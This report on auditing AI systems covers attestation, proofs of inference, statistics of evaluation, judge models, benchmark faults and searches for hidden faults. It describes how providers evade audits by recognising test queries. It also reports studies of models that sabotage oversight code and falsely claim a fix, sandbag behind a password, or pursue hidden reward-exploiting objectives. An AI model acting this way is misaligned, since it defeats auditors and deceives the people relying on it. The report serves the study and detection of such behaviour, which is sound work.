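Remote attestation lets the auditor check the hash against the code loaded on a running machine. The provider loads its code into a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns a report containing that number and a hash of the loaded code, signed with a key that traces to the manufacturer. The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old report (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026).

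*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes running the whole test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip. The company loads its encrypted weights and the auditor loads the encrypted questions, so neither can see what the other loaded. The chip then signs a record linking the score to hashes of the model, test code and questions, and the record is stored in a public log. When customers use the model later, a new attestation lets them check whether it is the one that was tested.

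The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, mainly because its sealed environment had to run on a slower general-purpose processor. The overhead is much smaller when the graphics processor has its own sealed mode. Cai and colleagues found that throughput fell by less than 3% for a small model handling 64 requests at once.

Suitable chips are on sale, but few services use them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) puts providers with sealed hardware at 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's daily traffic, though OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing the approach. The standards are new. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two other organisations developed TRACE, a standard for evidence about running AI systems, and handed it to the Linux Foundation (Kovacs, 2026, *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for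 AI Runtime Attestation*). A related standard ties weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Attestation also has limits that wider adoption won't remove. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack sealed environments. Someone also has to read the code behind the hash, because attestation only confirms which code is running. It would still succeed if that code sent half of all requests to a cheaper model.

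### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. For each reply, the provider computes a proof that a model with those weights produced that reply from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

Until recently, proving a large model's computation was too slow. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove that a model with 32 billion parameters processed 4,096 tokens. The proof takes more than 40 times as long as the processing and costs about 6 cents. The proofs reveal some information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

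Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which keeps the weights hidden and works on an open model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. Solberg, who built the competing system, notes that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token of a reply. The description "intermediate progress", quoted in Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), seems fair. Proofs can be faster if their guarantees are weaker. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports proofs that take milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an earlier system on a model with 7 billion parameters, but they no longer rest on cryptography alone.

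Both Sable and FlashProve convert the model into a version that calculates with whole numbers. In Solberg's test on Wikipedia text, the converted 32-billion-parameter model's top choice for the next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. An auditor relying on these proofs should therefore test the converted version, which is the one the proofs cover.

For a closed model in 2026, the most practical option is usually to compute the hashes on the company's premises and then monitor the public service for changes. Attestation is worth demanding where the provider has the hardware for it. Cryptographic proofs still take too much computation to produce for every reply, but an auditor could ask for them on a random sample.

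### How an auditee can pass without improving

A company that knows the test questions can correct only its system's answers to those questions. Suppose the vaccine chatbot gives false answers to 5% of questions, and the company has fixed the answers to 60% of the test questions. The measured rate will be 0.4 × 5% = 2%, which meets the criterion from the earlier example, while customers still get false answers 5% of the time.

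The company can also recognise test questions as they arrive and send them to a better model. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that matches incoming prompts against known benchmarks, answers those with the genuine model, and serves everyone else a cheap substitute. (Some models can recognise tests without any help from the company, which is a separate problem.)

If a dishonest company recognizes every audit query and answers it with the genuine model, the auditor receives exactly the replies an honest company would send. No statistical test can then flag the dishonest company more often than an honest one, however many queries the auditor sends.

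Substitution also becomes much harder to detect when a company recognises only some of the audit queries. If it substitutes a share *s* of its replies but recognises a share *r* of the audit queries, the auditor sees a substitution rate of only *s* × (1 − *r*). In one of the settings in *API-TAIL*, an audit of 200 requests detected substitution 69% of the time when it affected 10% of replies, but only 19% of the time when it affected 5%. A company that substituted 10% of its replies but recognised half of the audit queries would reduce the rate the auditor sees to 5% and escape most such audits.

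Auditors can reduce *r* by sending unannounced queries from ordinary customer accounts, at an ordinary pace and in the words customers use. Published benchmarks and questions like "What model are you?" are poor choices because they are easy to recognise.

Withholding the test questions keeps memorised answers from distorting the results. In the chatbot example, fresh questions would bring the measured rate back to about 5%, and a large gap between old and fresh questions of equal difficulty would be evidence of gaming. Once an auditor has sent a question through the company's normal service, the company may have a record of it, so the question can no longer be assumed secret. The sealed environment that Schnabl and colleagues built avoids this problem because the company never sees the questions.

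An auditor can use operating logs to check which system is being tested without relying on its replies. The auditor compares the records of audit queries with those of customers' queries from the same hours to see whether the same model, instructions and filters handled both. A company could leave out awkward records, so the auditor should also send some queries from ordinary accounts and look for them in the logs. If 5% of records are missing at random, 60 of these queries have a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing record. This calculation fails if the company can identify the queries, or if it rewrites records instead of deleting them. Rewriting is harder when the company has to file its logs with a third party as it creates them.

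### Terms of access

The contract between auditor and auditee affects the findings as much as the methods do, for example by limiting how long testers can work. Suppose skilled testers find a serious way round a product's safeguards about once every ten days of work, at random times. They then have a 61% chance of finding none in a five-day engagement and a 5% chance in a thirty-day engagement. An auditor who reports that testers found nothing should therefore also report how long they looked.

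The contract should also specify whether the safety filters are on. Testing with the filters off shows what the model could do if someone got round them or stole the weights, while testing with them on shows what an attacker can get from the product. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using a version with limited safety training to measure underlying abilities and one with representative safeguards for simulated attacks. It also acknowledges that assessors who want to repeat a developer's tests often have difficulty obtaining a nearly identical version of the model. In their opinion, auditors shouldn't present a result for one configuration as a result for another.

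If the company can veto publication, the public may hear only about the audits that went well. The auditor should have the right to publish the opinion whatever the result, and to list any access the company refused. Casper and colleagues argue that readers cannot interpret the results without knowing what access the auditor had.

A company can reasonably ask the auditor to remove personal data, trade secrets and instructions for attacks from the report. The contract should define these categories in advance, set a deadline for objections, and name somebody outside both organisations to settle disputes. Redactions can leave readers unable to check the reasoning, as in the evaluation group METR's reviews of Anthropic, so the auditor should mark each one in the report and note whether the conclusion depends on the missing material.

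### Examining sensitive material

Auditors can often study weights and documents without taking copies away, for example by working on site in a secure room with the company's equipment. Casper and colleagues think on-site work gives auditors more flexibility than remote access while keeping the risk of leaks low. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

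For remote work, the company can build an interface that runs the auditor's white-box tests on its own servers and returns only the results. The auditor can develop the tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. The interface is hard to design because some results that look harmless, such as the weights multiplied by the model's internal activity, may let someone reconstruct the weights.

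A third option is to restrict the most sensitive material to a few named auditors, who sign confidentiality agreements and report their findings to the rest of the team. Financial auditors already work under similar agreements and legal rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that such rules could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that a company's own employees pose, and employees may even be the greater risk because AI companies regularly recruit from each other. The named auditors should choose which files they open, and should compute the hashes themselves so that the rest of the team can tie the findings to a specific version.

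## Estimating how often a model fails

Customers will ask the vaccine chatbot far more questions than any auditor can check, so the auditor has to grade a sample of its answers and estimate the failure rate from those. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) recommends treating the questions in every language-model test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and the score as an estimate with a margin of error. At the time, most developers published a percentage for each model without a margin of error and put the highest one in bold.

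*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduces AI 800-3, a guide to statistical models for AI testing. The guide distinguishes two quantities that a score can estimate: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because another set of questions might have been easier or harder, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Auditors nearly always make claims about the wider population, and they should then report the wider interval, which is the one for generalized accuracy. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark of 100 tasks that each model attempts five times, reports a headline interval for the choice of tasks and a separate one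 for variation between runs.

### Drawing the test items

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 independent items correctly. The standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies from one sample to the next, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the proportion answered correctly and *n* is the number of items. Here it is about 0.95 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about ±1.9 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many items.

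The calculation assumes that the items are a random sample from a defined population. For the chatbot, the population could be every vaccine question customers asked in a given month, and the auditor could sample from the logs. An auditor who includes extra questions on a dangerous subject, such as allergic reactions, has to give each of them less weight when calculating the overall rate. The margin of error doesn't account for the bias in a benchmark built from whatever questions were easy to collect.

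The calculation also assumes that items are independent, which fails when they come in groups. If ten questions concern the same leaflet, a model that misreads the leaflet may get all ten wrong. The intra-group correlation, *ρ*, measures this tendency. It is 0 when results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 when the model always gets a group's items all right or all wrong. For groups of *m* items, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The margin grows by a factor of the square root of 3.7, from 1.9 to about 3.6 points, and the 1,000 items give only as much information as about 270 independent ones.

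Miller measured how much grouping affects the standard error on real tests that have several questions about each passage of text. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, so an auditor can't tell from the format alone how much grouping will increase it.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether earlier results can predict how strongly results on problems from the same source are correlated. GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates, had a correlation of about 0.74 within templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, an ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. SWE-bench Verified,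 a coding test with tasks from 12 software projects, had a correlation of only about 0.04 within projects. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 random ones.

A test with very few groups can't be used to estimate the correlation within groups. When all 40 coding tasks came from one project, a standard method that resamples whole projects produced intervals that never contained the true score. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from a pilot or from earlier systems. On SWE-bench Verified, results from ten earlier submissions predicted the effect of grouping to within 3% for a typical new submission, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. The prediction had to account for the small number of projects, which the simple formula doesn't do.

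### Choosing prompts and settings

A model's score also depends on its instructions, its tools and how long it may reason before answering. The right settings depend on the claim being tested. To check how often customers receive false answers, the auditor should test the product as customers get it. Before concluding that a model cannot do something, the auditor should try hard to elicit the ability, because a poor prompt can make a model fail at something it is able to do.

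NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends dividing test items into three separate sets. The tester explores the model's behaviour on two to five items, adjusts the prompts and settings on a tuning set, and reports results only from an evaluation set not used for tuning. The guidance describes reporting a score on the tuning items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. NIST had already covered many of the same practices in its draft AI 800-2, which it opened for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

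NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning as a starting point. With 1,000 items, that leaves about 250 for the evaluation, and the margin on a 90% score is about ±3.7 points, twice what it would be with all 1,000. NAAIMES adds that the number of tuning items matters more than their share, so an auditor with a large test can tune on a small part of it.

Testers can often detect weak elicitation from scores and transcripts. The score may rise sharply when the tester allows more reasoning, or fall well below what others have published for the same model. Transcripts may show refusals, misread instructions, or correct answers in a format that the scoring software rejects. Testers can also mistake a change in the scaffolding for a change in the model. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffolding for *SWE-bench Verified* in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the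 upgrade aren't directly comparable.

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's score when the tester rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. Suppose five sensible wordings give scores of 86%, 88%, 90%, 91% and 93% on the same 1,000 items. The standard deviation between wordings is 2.7 points, nearly three times the standard error from the choice of items. An auditor who had used one wording and reported ±1.9 points would have missed the larger source of error, and testing more items with that wording wouldn't have revealed it.

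### Repeating each item

Language models often give different answers to the same question. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the model's inconsistency on each question. Asking each question more than once reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, whereas four times as many questions would cut it by three quarters.

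The benefit of repeating questions depends on the test. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about the validity of logical arguments. The models' answers to the same question varied more on the logic set, so repeats would help more there. On the tables, more of the variation was between questions, so adding new questions would help more than repeating existing ones.

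An auditor who asks 1,000 questions four times each should average the four scores for each question and calculate the standard error from the 1,000 averages. Treating the 4,000 answers as independent would overstate the precision of the estimate.

Some testers try to avoid the problem by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. Suppose a model's chances of answering a set of true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the variation within questions but triples the variation between them. The total variation with one answer per question stays the same, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it. The change can also bias the score. If the chances are spread evenly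 between one third and 1, the average score rises from 67% to 75%.

### Scoring replies with another model

Many auditors use a second language model, called a judge, to grade replies, because few can afford to have people read 10,000 of them. A judge can miss bad replies and flag good ones. Its sensitivity is the share of bad replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good replies that it passes.

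Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 4% of the vaccine chatbot's replies as false. The auditor can correct the rate as follows:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.88 ≈ 2.3%

The corrected rate is much lower because nearly half of the judge's flags are wrong. Of every 1,000 replies, about 23 are false, and the judge flags 20 or 21 of them. It also flags 2% of the 977 good replies, which adds about 20 false alarms.

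Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the same correction.

That uncertainty can be large when failures are rare. The corrected rate would be 1.1% if the judge's specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.98, and 3.4% if it were 0.99. Suppose the auditor has 10,000 judged replies and measures the judge's error rates on 200 false and 200 good replies that people have labelled. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the 95% interval for the chatbot's true rate runs from 0 to about 4.1%. With 2,000 labelled good replies instead of 200, the interval narrows to between 1.4% and 3.1%, which is still too wide to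 show whether the chatbot meets a 2% limit.

An auditor would have to read nearly 9,000 randomly chosen replies to find 200 false ones, so they would probably add known falsehoods to the labelled set. The correction still works when the labelled set and the real replies contain different shares of falsehoods, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. But planted falsehoods may be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the measured sensitivity will be too high.

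An auditor with 2,200 human labels could get a narrower interval without the judge. If reviewers read 2,200 randomly chosen replies and found 50 false ones, the interval would be about 1.7% to 3.0%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies. Human labels alone also gave more precise estimates there than any of the judges with correction. But on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, a corrected judge did better than human labels alone. Judges are most useful when they are very accurate, or when an auditor can reuse one set of labels for many versions of a product.

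### How stable judges are

A judge may also give different verdicts on identical inputs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two models' replies to 50 prompts, ten times each, with identical inputs and the temperature set to zero. Its verdict was the same all ten times on 40 prompts. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time on average, so the disagreement rate across all 50 prompts was 6.4%. The same model won overall in every run.

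Results from other tests vary widely. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the language model Luna agreed with its own earlier verdict on 71 of 82 items (86.6%). A second system, Jev, judged items from a chemistry test five times each and changed its verdict at least once on only about 3% of them, all of which were close calls according to its own probabilities. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, across 29 tasks, it took an average of 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of 50 runs.

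This instability matters more for close comparisons than for large differences. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes a check in which one judge scored 200 examples per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the gap between good and bad models, but about as large as the gap between models ranked next to each other.

A judge can reach the same verdict repeatedly while giving different reasons for it. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had judges check whether two human-resources applications followed their instructions. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but when a judge had to count words, its stated reasons matched in as few as 19% of runs because it reported different counts. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything that code can check. Taking the majority vote over repeated runs removes random disagreement,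 but it does not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. The auditor can detect such mistakes only by comparing the verdicts with human labels.

### Faulty answer keys and leaked questions

Automated tests can go wrong even without a judge. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark, after three engineers had reviewed each of its 500 tasks. Each task gives the model a description of a software fault and the code that contains it. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. The score became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

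OpenAI abandoned the benchmark 18 months later. Its report *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

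The company chose those tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks still make up 16% of it. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Differences between leading models near that level could easily reflect how they handled the faulty tasks.

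Some models had also seen the answers in training, a fault known as contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option that the description didn't mention, but the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's identification number.

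The grading was too lenient in other places. METR asked four maintainers of three of the software projects to review fixes that had passed the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). Overly strict tests can therefore lower a score while leaked answers and lenient tests inflate it, and nobody can tell from the total how far these errors cancel out.

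OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. The best pass rate on the full set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

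A faulty answer key is likely when strong models all fail the same item, especially if they give the same "wrong" answer. Contamination is likely when a model solves an item that lacks the information needed to answer it, recites the text of an item, or does much worse on new items of equal difficulty. The auditor should read the items behind such results before trusting the total score.

Keeping test items private reduces the risk of contamination. NIST has started a programme, AITE, that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026). But a private test can still have errors in its answer key, and they are harder for outsiders to notice.

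### Comparing two models

An auditor may need to know whether a new version fails more often than the old one. Suppose version A answers 90% of 1,000 items correctly and version B answers 88%. If each version was tested on its own random set of items, the margin of error on the 2-point difference would be about ±2.7 points, too wide to show which is better.

If both versions answered the same items, the auditor can compare them item by item. Suppose both got 80 items wrong, A alone got 20 wrong and B alone got 40 wrong. The 940 items on which they had the same result don't show which version is better, and their difficulty no longer adds noise. The standard error now depends on the 60 items where the versions differed and falls to 0.77 points. The 95% interval for A's advantage runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the data now favour A without any extra items being tested.

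Pairing helps when models tend to do badly on the same questions. Pairing halves the variance of the difference between two models' scores, by Miller's formula, if the scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Such comparisons are possible only if developers publish results for each question as well as the totals.

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Suppose each question is scored from 0 to 1 and the difference between two models' scores has a variance of 1/9 across questions. Miller calculates that a paired test then needs about 970 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points. When questions are limited, asking each one several times can help. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 percentage points if each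 model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. If a small test shows no significant difference between two versions, it may have had too little power to detect one.

Ranking many models also makes false differences more likely. Nine models make 36 pairs, so with the usual 5% threshold, about two pairs would appear to differ by chance even if all the models were equally good. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction for the 36 comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and covers tests with grouped questions.

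### Few failures, or none

The usual margin of error is unreliable in small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's formula, which gives an interval of 84% to 100% for the 20-question test, or a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. In their simulations of small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals.

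When a test produces no failures, the rule of three gives a quick upper bound on the failure rate. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 0.1%. If people use the product ten million times, that result is compatible with up to 10,000 failures.

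The bound is too low if the trials are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 300 questions, each worded in ten ways, and the correlation between wordings is as high as Qiu found for mathematics templates. The trials then provide only as much information as about 390 independent ones, and the bound rises to nearly 0.8%, or more than 75,000 failures in ten million uses. The auditor can't estimate the correlation from these trials because every trial had the same result, so the auditor has to take it from other tests or assume a cautious value.

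Some dependencies make the bound meaningless however many trials the auditor runs. NAAIMES warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. If all 3,000 trials contain such a cue, they provide little evidence about ordinary use. A judge that never recognises a certain kind of failure will also report none of that kind, even in three million trials.

Real use also differs from a random sample of last month's logs. A person who discovers a prompt that gets round the safeguards can use it repeatedly and share it, so the same failure may occur thousands of times. The rule of three applies only to failures that people run into by accident while using the product as the test assumed. Even then, showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, so an auditor concerned with rarer faults has to search for them deliberately.

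## Searching a model for unknown faults

An auditor searching for unknown faults does not know in advance what a failure will look like. The aim is to learn whether the model ever does something harmful, so strange, hostile and contrived inputs are all useful. A fair sample of ordinary use, which an auditor needs to estimate the rate of a known kind of failure, would be a slow way to search.

One confirmed example proves that a fault exists. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which a model is asked to repair a crashing program that scans other models' output for signs of deception. The model rewrites the program so that it no longer checks for anything, then reports that the crash is fixed. The researchers had trained the model to sabotage such work, but an auditor who didn't know that would need few further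 transcripts to advise against using the model.

The auditor has to confirm the example by reproducing it and ruling out an honest mistake or an effect of the search method. When *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, for instance, the models often claimed to misbehave in ways they did not.

Finding no fault is much weaker evidence than finding one, because either the model is sound or the search missed a fault. The strength of this evidence depends on the detection rate, the probability that the method finds a fault that is present.

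### Ways of searching

In expert red-teaming, people with relevant skills, such as security engineers or doctors, try to make the system misbehave. They can work with black-box access, but they need time, and the results depend heavily on who does the testing. For the work to count as audit evidence, the team should record each approach it tried, including those that failed, and the hours spent.

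An automated auditing agent is a language model that uses software tools to search another model for faults. Petri, an open-source agent from Anthropic, expands short instructions into long conversations with the model under test and scores the transcripts. These agents work best when they can write the model's hidden instructions and the opening words of its replies, which many public products don't allow. They can hold thousands of conversations, but a person still has to read the worst transcripts.

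Inspecting a model's internals requires white-box access and people who can interpret the results. A common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in internal activity, such as one that accompanies lying. *AgentDecept* (2026) fed records of AI agents at work into a second model and probed that model's activity for signs that the agent had falsified something. When set to flag 2% of innocent turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the dishonest records. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. False alarms also accumulate in longer records. If one flagged turn is enough to flag a record, and turns are independent, an innocent record of 20 turns has a 33% chance of a false alarm at the 2% setting.

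Auditors who can modify a model's weights can also search for hidden behaviours by training it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) builds on the idea that a model should learn a behaviour faster if it already has that behaviour in hidden form. The auditor briefly trains the model towards a suspected behaviour and measures how quickly it learns. The method's reliability depends on how many parameters the auditor allows to change.

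Finally, the auditor can search the training data for material from which the model could have learned a fault. This requires outside-the-box access and software that finds passages by meaning, since there is too much data for anyone to read. A suspicious passage shows only what the model may have learned, so the auditor then has to test whether the model behaves that way.

### What finding nothing is worth

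Suppose an auditor estimates before a search that there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain kind of fault, and the search method finds such faults half the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the fault, and the search finds it in 50 of them. It finds nothing in the other 950, of which 50 have the fault. The chance of a fault after a search that finds nothing is therefore 50/950, or about 5.3%. If the method found such faults 90% of the time, the chance would be 10/910, or about 1.1%.

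In general, if *p* is the chance beforehand and *d* is the detection rate,

chance of a fault after finding nothing = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

| Detection rate | Remaining chance if it was 10% before | Remaining chance if it was 30% before |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 8.0% | 25.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The starting chance is a judgement, and readers may reasonably disagree about it. The auditor should therefore publish the detection rate so that readers can use their own starting chance.

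If two searches each find half of all faults and miss faults independently, together they would find 75%. If both found nothing, a 10% chance that the model has a particular fault would fall to 2.7%. Running the same agent twice adds much less, because the second run tends to miss the same faults.

The formula also assumes that the auditor investigates every alarm and discards the false ones. If nobody does, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured both rates for an AI model that reviews other models' code. After eight readings, it had flagged 30.0% of the defective programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. If a tenth of all programs were defective, the chance of a defect would be only about 17% for a flagged program and 8.5% for an unflagged one. Pooling twenty readings from three families of models raised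 the detection rate to 48.2% and the false alarm rate to 36.0%.

In related studies of scientific results and data, Dong also found that some apparent false alarms were correct, because the reviewer had flagged real defects in items that Dong had prepared as clean. Anyone who measures a false alarm rate should therefore check whether each alarm points to a real defect before counting it as false.

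### Measuring detection rates with planted faults

To measure a detection rate, researchers need models whose faults they already know. In an exercise called an auditing game, they train a fault into a model and ask people who don't know what the fault is to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored it during training, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams then audited the model. The three that discovered the objective had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only converse with the model. This suggests that access matters, but the teams also differed in skill. Four attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes give a 95% Wilson interval of about 30% to 95%.

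People can't play the same game twice because they already know the answer, but software agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same model to investigate, and it solved the game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching the training data were essential to winning. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may be too high.

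A second agent, which looks for any kind of worrying behaviour, found seven of ten planted faults, but it also produced many doubtful transcripts for a person to review.

None of these results shows how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model as faulty. Taylor, Black and colleagues tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 hours of working time to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and probing the models' internals. They identified one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly classified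 all three harmless models as sandbagging.

In a second, 80-hour phase, the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved a harmless model too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues decline to give a detection rate because they had only one team of auditors and ten models, including those in a practice round.

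Treutlein and colleagues got a much better result with an easier task. They prepared three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and two harmless ones, without training the saboteurs to hide. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who normally reviews Anthropic's models before release had two hours to study its reports. He classified all five models correctly. Petri alone had exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but the averages and overall summary obscured them. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

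Three detections out of three are compatible with a detection rate as low as 44%, and no false alarms in two harmless models are compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 66%. Larger sets of planted faults give more precise figures. AuditBench has 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent investigates one model and submits ten guesses about its planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

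The agent named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The rate rose to 58.0% with the most useful tool, in which another model wrote many opening fragments of text for the model under test to continue. Tools for reading a model's internals helped on some models, but never as much as the best conversational tools. Some tools produced good evidence that the agent misread or ignored. For example, the agent was given summaries that described a model's rising enthusiasm over a conversation, but it concluded that the behaviour was flattery.

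Detection rates vary widely between faults, which the averages don't show. Using conversation alone, the agent found excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. If each fault had a 10% chance of being present, a search that found nothing would lower that to 0.7% for the first behaviour and 7.5% for the second. An auditor should therefore give a detection rate for each kind of fault. AuditBench cannot be used to measure the corresponding false alarm rates, since every model in it has a planted fault.

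### Are planted faults easier to find?

Planted faults may be easier to detect than accidental ones. Researchers usually install them with brief, narrow training, which alters a small and fairly readable part of the model's internal activity. A fault that emerged from ordinary training could be more diffuse. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and Bricken and colleagues warn that artificial behaviours may not represent real ones.

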